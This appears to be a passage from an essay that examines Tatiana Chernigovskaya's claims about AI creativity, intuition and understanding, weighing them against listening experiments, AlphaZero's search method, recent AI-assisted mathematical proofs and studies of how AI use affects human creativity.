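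Trained musicians have done worse on plain melodies. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 advanced music students. Chang had composed six of them, a small generator trained on his earlier melodies had produced six, and he had lightly revised the generator's output for the other six. All used the same virtual instrument, so students couldn't rely on voice or recording quality to identify the machine's work. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The students identified 31.2% of the machine's melodies and 45.3% of the human ones, yet their average confidence was 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, above the midpoint. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* describes earlier studies of artworks and poetry that also found near-chance accuracy and high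 certainty. These results are a good reason not to treat someone's certainty as proof of whether a person or a machine made a work.

The students did rate the human melodies higher, at 4.25 out of 7 against 3.82 for the machine's. Perhaps they were responding to something they couldn't name, as Chernigovskaya would expect. But there were only six melodies of each kind, and Chang may have picked six of his better ones.

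*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) overstates the result of an even smaller test when it concludes that experts can't tell a machine's music from Beethoven's. Twenty highly trained listeners heard one sample of each. Nine took the Beethoven for the human piece, nine took the machine's, and two were unsure. Nine right answers out of 18 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%, and one sample can't represent Beethoven's music.

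### What an undetectable work would prove

Suppose experts with plenty of time could never tell machine-made works from human ones. If creation means making new meaning, it would follow that a finished work need not show whether its maker meant anything by it, but not that the machine meant something. A widower may receive two condolence cards with the same words, one from an old friend and one that a funeral company's software sent to every customer. He can't tell from the words that only his friend's card expresses someone's sorrow.

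Chernigovskaya can use this argument, but it makes her appeal to art historians irrelevant. If the meaning of a work depends on where it came from, the difference between human and machine art may be invisible, and neither a blind test nor a sharp eye can count for or against her. If the difference has to be visible in the work, the experts' acumen matters again, but so does trained writers' preference for prose from fine-tuned models. NIA Nizhny Novgorod reports that she argued in an August 2026 lecture that outwardly convincing behaviour does not show human understanding, which suggests the first view, but her answer about Caravaggio relies on the second.

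Audiences seem to care where a work came from. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* reports that attributing music to AI can suppress the stories people hear in it. In one of its experiments, 300 people heard clips by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, along with AI pieces modelled on them, and were given varying information about the composer. This fits Chernigovskaya's idea that meaning arises between a maker and a recipient, because listeners who think nobody is behind the music may stop looking for meaning in it. But the effect depends on what the listener believes, so a false label could encourage someone to find a story in a machine's piece.

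None of these tests quite measures what she means by creation. Participants judge who made a work, or which of two is better, usually after one short encounter. In a closer test, trained readers would interpret unlabelled poems by people and machines, then interpret them again after several rereadings over a few months. On the view she takes from Lotman, they should keep finding something new in a real poem. If they found something new just as often in the machine's poems, she would have to explain what those poems lacked without appealing to anything a reader could find in them.

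## Intuition, discovery and genius, and how her view has changed

In 2021 Chernigovskaya credited machines with something close to intuition, which she later called the source of scientific discovery. The examples in her semiosis essay were two Google DeepMind programs. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, then defeated Stockfish, the leading chess program.

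Chernigovskaya was struck that AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. She described its play as more "holistic", with moves that looked absurd or wrong in the short run but served a single aim. In go, too, the programs gave up stones for the initiative where people usually would not. She wrote that the "semantic gap between intuition and logic" had been overcome, and compared this to a "cognitive attack" on people's ideas about their own intellect.

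### How AlphaZero manages with less search

Chess programs can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and estimate who is better off in the positions they reach. In 2017 Stockfish made that estimate with formulas that people had written, which gave points for things like extra pieces and a safe king. AlphaZero used a neural network that gave each position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The network also gave each legal move a probability *P*, which is roughly how promising the move looks before the program looks ahead.

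At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score:

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, *N* is how often the search has visited the current position, *n* is how often it has tried this move, and *c* sets how much it explores. At first *n* is zero and the choice depends largely on the hunch *P*. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the results of the search.

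If a player has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences over four turns. If the network puts nearly all its probability on three moves each time, it has to look closely at only 3⁴, or 81. The real difference between the network and Stockfish was smaller, because Stockfish also had rules for skipping unpromising lines.

AlphaZero started with random moves and played about 44 million training games of chess. Training adjusted its network so that its predicted results matched the results of those games more closely, and its move probabilities more closely matched the moves its search had ranked highest. The network's immediate assessment of a position therefore summarizes earlier calculation.

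The figures Chernigovskaya cites make AlphaZero look more efficient than it was. It examined fewer positions than Stockfish, but its network needed far more arithmetic for each one than Stockfish's formulas did, and it ran on specialised chips, so it did not necessarily compute less. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in 2020 and became stronger by combining it with fast search, so intuition had not simply beaten logic.

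### Whether "intuition" is the right word

AlphaZero's network fits the description of acumen rather well. It evaluates a position immediately, using a rule that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read off its millions of numbers. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how good such judgement can be when a program doesn't look ahead. They trained a network on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

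The most famous example is less clear. In the September 2024 interview that St Petersburg University republished, Chernigovskaya called AlphaGo's victory a "wake-up call" and described an "incredibly beautiful" move that nobody had made before. She said that the experts could not understand where it came from. She probably meant move 37 of the second game against Lee. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and DeepMind reported that the program put the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000. But its search, guided by its estimates of who would win, favoured the move. The move therefore came at least partly from calculation that corrected a first impression. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely, so people can also play moves that seem to come from nowhere.

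In the same interview she defined intuition as something "not done by algorithm", which nobody can schedule. Scientists make discoveries with it, she said, not with a slide rule. They already know a lot, and it suddenly begins to make sense to them.

"Not done by algorithm" could mean that people can't state the steps they followed, which is just as true of AlphaZero's network. Or it could mean that no algorithm is at work, which excludes every program by definition and is hard to reconcile with what she wrote about AlphaZero in 2021. Her description of discovery suggests a better distinction. The rules of chess define what counts as winning for AlphaZero, while a scientist with facts that don't fit together often has to work out what would count as an answer.

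### The Newton question

According to St Petersburg University, Chernigovskaya asked at the Academy of Sciences conference what people would do if AI acquired everything she said it still lacked, such as a body and a society of its own, and began making discoveries like Newton's or art comparable to that of the greatest masters. The date of RIA Novosti's *Member of the Russian Academy of Sciences assesses possibility to model artificial consciousness* (2024), a report on another talk there, places the conference in October 2024.

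This is the nearest she comes to a standard of genius that a machine could meet, though she was asking about humanity's future, not proposing a test for machines. A month earlier she had told RIA Novosti that a person has to be born an Einstein or a Mozart, but that even a wonderful brain may come to nothing without hard work and the right surroundings. Had Bach been born to a farmer, she said, he would probably never have seen a harpsichord. This helps explain why geniuses are rare, but not what a genius does. People can at least compare a machine's work with Newton's discoveries and the masters' paintings.

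The closest case so far is in mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the function ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros have real part ½, apart from a well-understood series. This limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

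Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the last. People then have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). According to the same article, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

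The proof answered a question Riemann had posed, but it can still be compared with Newton's work, because Newton answered other people's questions too. In 1684 Edmond Halley asked him what path a planet would follow if the sun's pull weakened with the square of the distance. Newton replied that it would be an ellipse, and his work on that answer grew into the *Principia*. The difference is that Newton also supplied new concepts, such as a single force that acts on both the moon and a falling apple, which people could use to ask new questions.

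An AI proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, together with a version in Lean, may come closer to that kind of novelty. It is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two items, so that choosing a colour for one fixes the colour of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the rules can hold together, while in others hardly any can. The conjecture is that even telling these two kinds apart is as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

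This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines only recombine. Even if the construction rearranges older mathematics at some level, so does most human mathematics. Moshkovitz also has the kind of acumen that Chernigovskaya trusts in art historians and doctors. If specialists' judgment counts when they find a machine's work lacking, it should also count when they find something new in it.

Both proofs also came from systems without a body or a society of their own. In her question, Chernigovskaya placed these before the great discoveries, but AI has made major discoveries without either. She could still argue that a discovery like Newton's, which changes how people see the physical world, requires the other things on her list.

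### Solving and understanding

In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners had already objected to treating solved problems as the measure of success. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Mathematicians usually value a proof of a famous conjecture partly for the methods and ideas they expect to learn from it.

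The Riemann proof fits this objection well, because people now know that the hypothesis is true but most have learned very little about why. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

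In Chernigovskaya's theory, understanding is compression, and meaning requires a recipient who can grasp it. By this standard, a proof of that length has yet to produce much understanding, and most of it has no recipient yet. The Unique Games proof does better, since Moshkovitz understood it well enough to recognise a new construction. Any part of the Riemann proof that Alpöge or others can explain, such as Claude's late suggestion, would also do better.

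So on her account, the Riemann proof could become more of a creation as people come to understand it, even if the proof itself stays the same. People already treat difficult art this way when they say that only later listeners understood a composer's late quartets. An unreadable proof is therefore weak evidence that machines cannot create, because mathematicians, perhaps with the help of AI, may shorten it.

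### What has changed since 2021

Chernigovskaya wrote in 2021 that the gap between intuition and logic had been overcome. In October 2024 she said that AI might seem to have closed its semantic gap with natural intelligence, but had not done so yet. The two statements are consistent because they concern different gaps. The first gap is between two ways of choosing a move and the second is between a machine and a whole human mind, so a program can close the first without closing the second.

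She also did not declare in 2021 that machines could never close the second gap. Her essay lists as open questions whether language, consciousness and thinking are unique to people, and whether anyone could fully reproduce a person's inner world. Her insistence on the word "yet" in 2024 is consistent with that. So is an undated interview with the news agency TASS, in which she said that people would lose the competition with AI, and that AI has no plans of its own now but might have them in a year.

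Her tone has changed much more. In 2021 she treated the strange moves in go mainly as a lesson for neuroscience. She answered "And if not?" to the argument that people might have found such strategies themselves after another couple of thousand years of play, and suggested that researchers were looking in the brain only for what they already knew about. By 2024 she was speaking of a moral crisis, and in March 2025 she warned that people would not be able to switch AI off. The setting may explain part of this shift, since she wrote the 2021 essay for philosophers, while journalists ask her about danger.

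Chernigovskaya's clearest recorded surprise at AI came from the Chinese model DeepSeek. She told St Petersburg University in March 2025 that the rector of a major Moscow university had asked it who she was. Within minutes it produced a detailed analysis of her career, covering her teachers, her early work and how her interests had developed. She was shocked, and at first thought a person had written a paper about her. She said she would find it hard to write anything so detailed about a colleague, because she would have to work out which ideas the person had taken up and which they had abandoned. She concluded that neural networks can analyse information as well as collect it.

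Five months earlier she had said AI thinks only syntactically. Working out which ideas a scholar abandoned is hard to describe as syntax, and she did not explain how the two remarks fit together. The episode also gives her less reason to trust her ability to tell who wrote a text, because she took DeepSeek's text for a person's work even though it was about the subject she knows best. In September 2024 she had said she could sense "from a mile away" when a student had not written a paper, though she could not prove it. With students she was relying on what she knew of their abilities.

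Her August 2026 lecture, given before the two proofs, leaves it unclear whether her view has changed further. Even if her ambiguous "most likely, yes" meant that cognition could arise without biology, it would not have reversed her view, because she had already left that possibility open. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she also said that cognition is not unique to people and mentioned a colleague who identifies "talented" individuals among ants.

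Her position on whether AI can have a world view has shifted slightly. In 2024 she said that artificial systems were incapable of constructing one. In 2026 she still denied that they had a real one, but granted that a well-trained system behaves as if it did. She has several times raised her estimate of what machines can do and how soon, but no dated statement shows her giving up the claim that they don't understand.

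### Why she wants people to keep the creative work

Chernigovskaya welcomes AI for routine work, such as going through thousands of X-rays. In 2025 she told the university that tasks requiring creativity and new ideas belong to people. She gives two reasons, only one of which depends on evidence about how AI affects its users.

The other reason is about what people would do with their lives. If machines took over all the brain work, she asked, would people "simply eat hamburgers"? In 2024 she asked why anyone who has the real Dürer would need another "Dürer", and why people would not leave at least a little for themselves to do. This argument would hold even if machines surpassed every human artist, and it would matter most then, since nobody needs to defend a job that only people can do.

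She also told RIA Novosti that she would have university students write in the style of the historian and novelist Nikolay Karamzin. This is compatible with her view that a machine writing like Pushkin is doing a pupil's exercise. She wants the exercise to improve the student and doesn't expect anyone to need the imitations themselves.

Her evidence-based reason is that delegating complex thinking can weaken a person's own creative abilities. She said there had been little large-scale research but that several journal articles worried her. The most direct test is probably *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), in which Harsh Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total. In one, participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, and in the other, they looked for a word that linked three given words. Some participants got answers from a language model,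 some got coaching from one, and some worked alone. Then everyone worked without help.

AI improved people's results while they were using it, but the benefit did not carry over to the final stage, where people who had received help sometimes did worse than those who had worked alone throughout. Coaching did not reliably prevent this. These results support Chernigovskaya's warning. However, the experiments measured what happened shortly after people used AI on brief tasks, so they can't show that someone who drafts with a chatbot for five years will lose the ability to write a novel.

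*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, covered a longer period. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over several months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the session in which the groups swapped conditions. Weaker connectivity is also not the same as weaker creativity, and Chernigovskaya would have to agree, since she doubts that brain measurements can reveal meaning.

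Evidence from professional go suggests the opposite. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, the professionals made better decisions and tried new moves more often. This didn't take them another two thousand years, though they first had to see that other ways of playing were possible.

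These players study with programs but have to play their official games alone, which may be why AI helped them. Chernigovskaya similarly recommends that students who might have a chatbot write their dissertations be made to defend the work aloud and answer questions that test whether they understand it.
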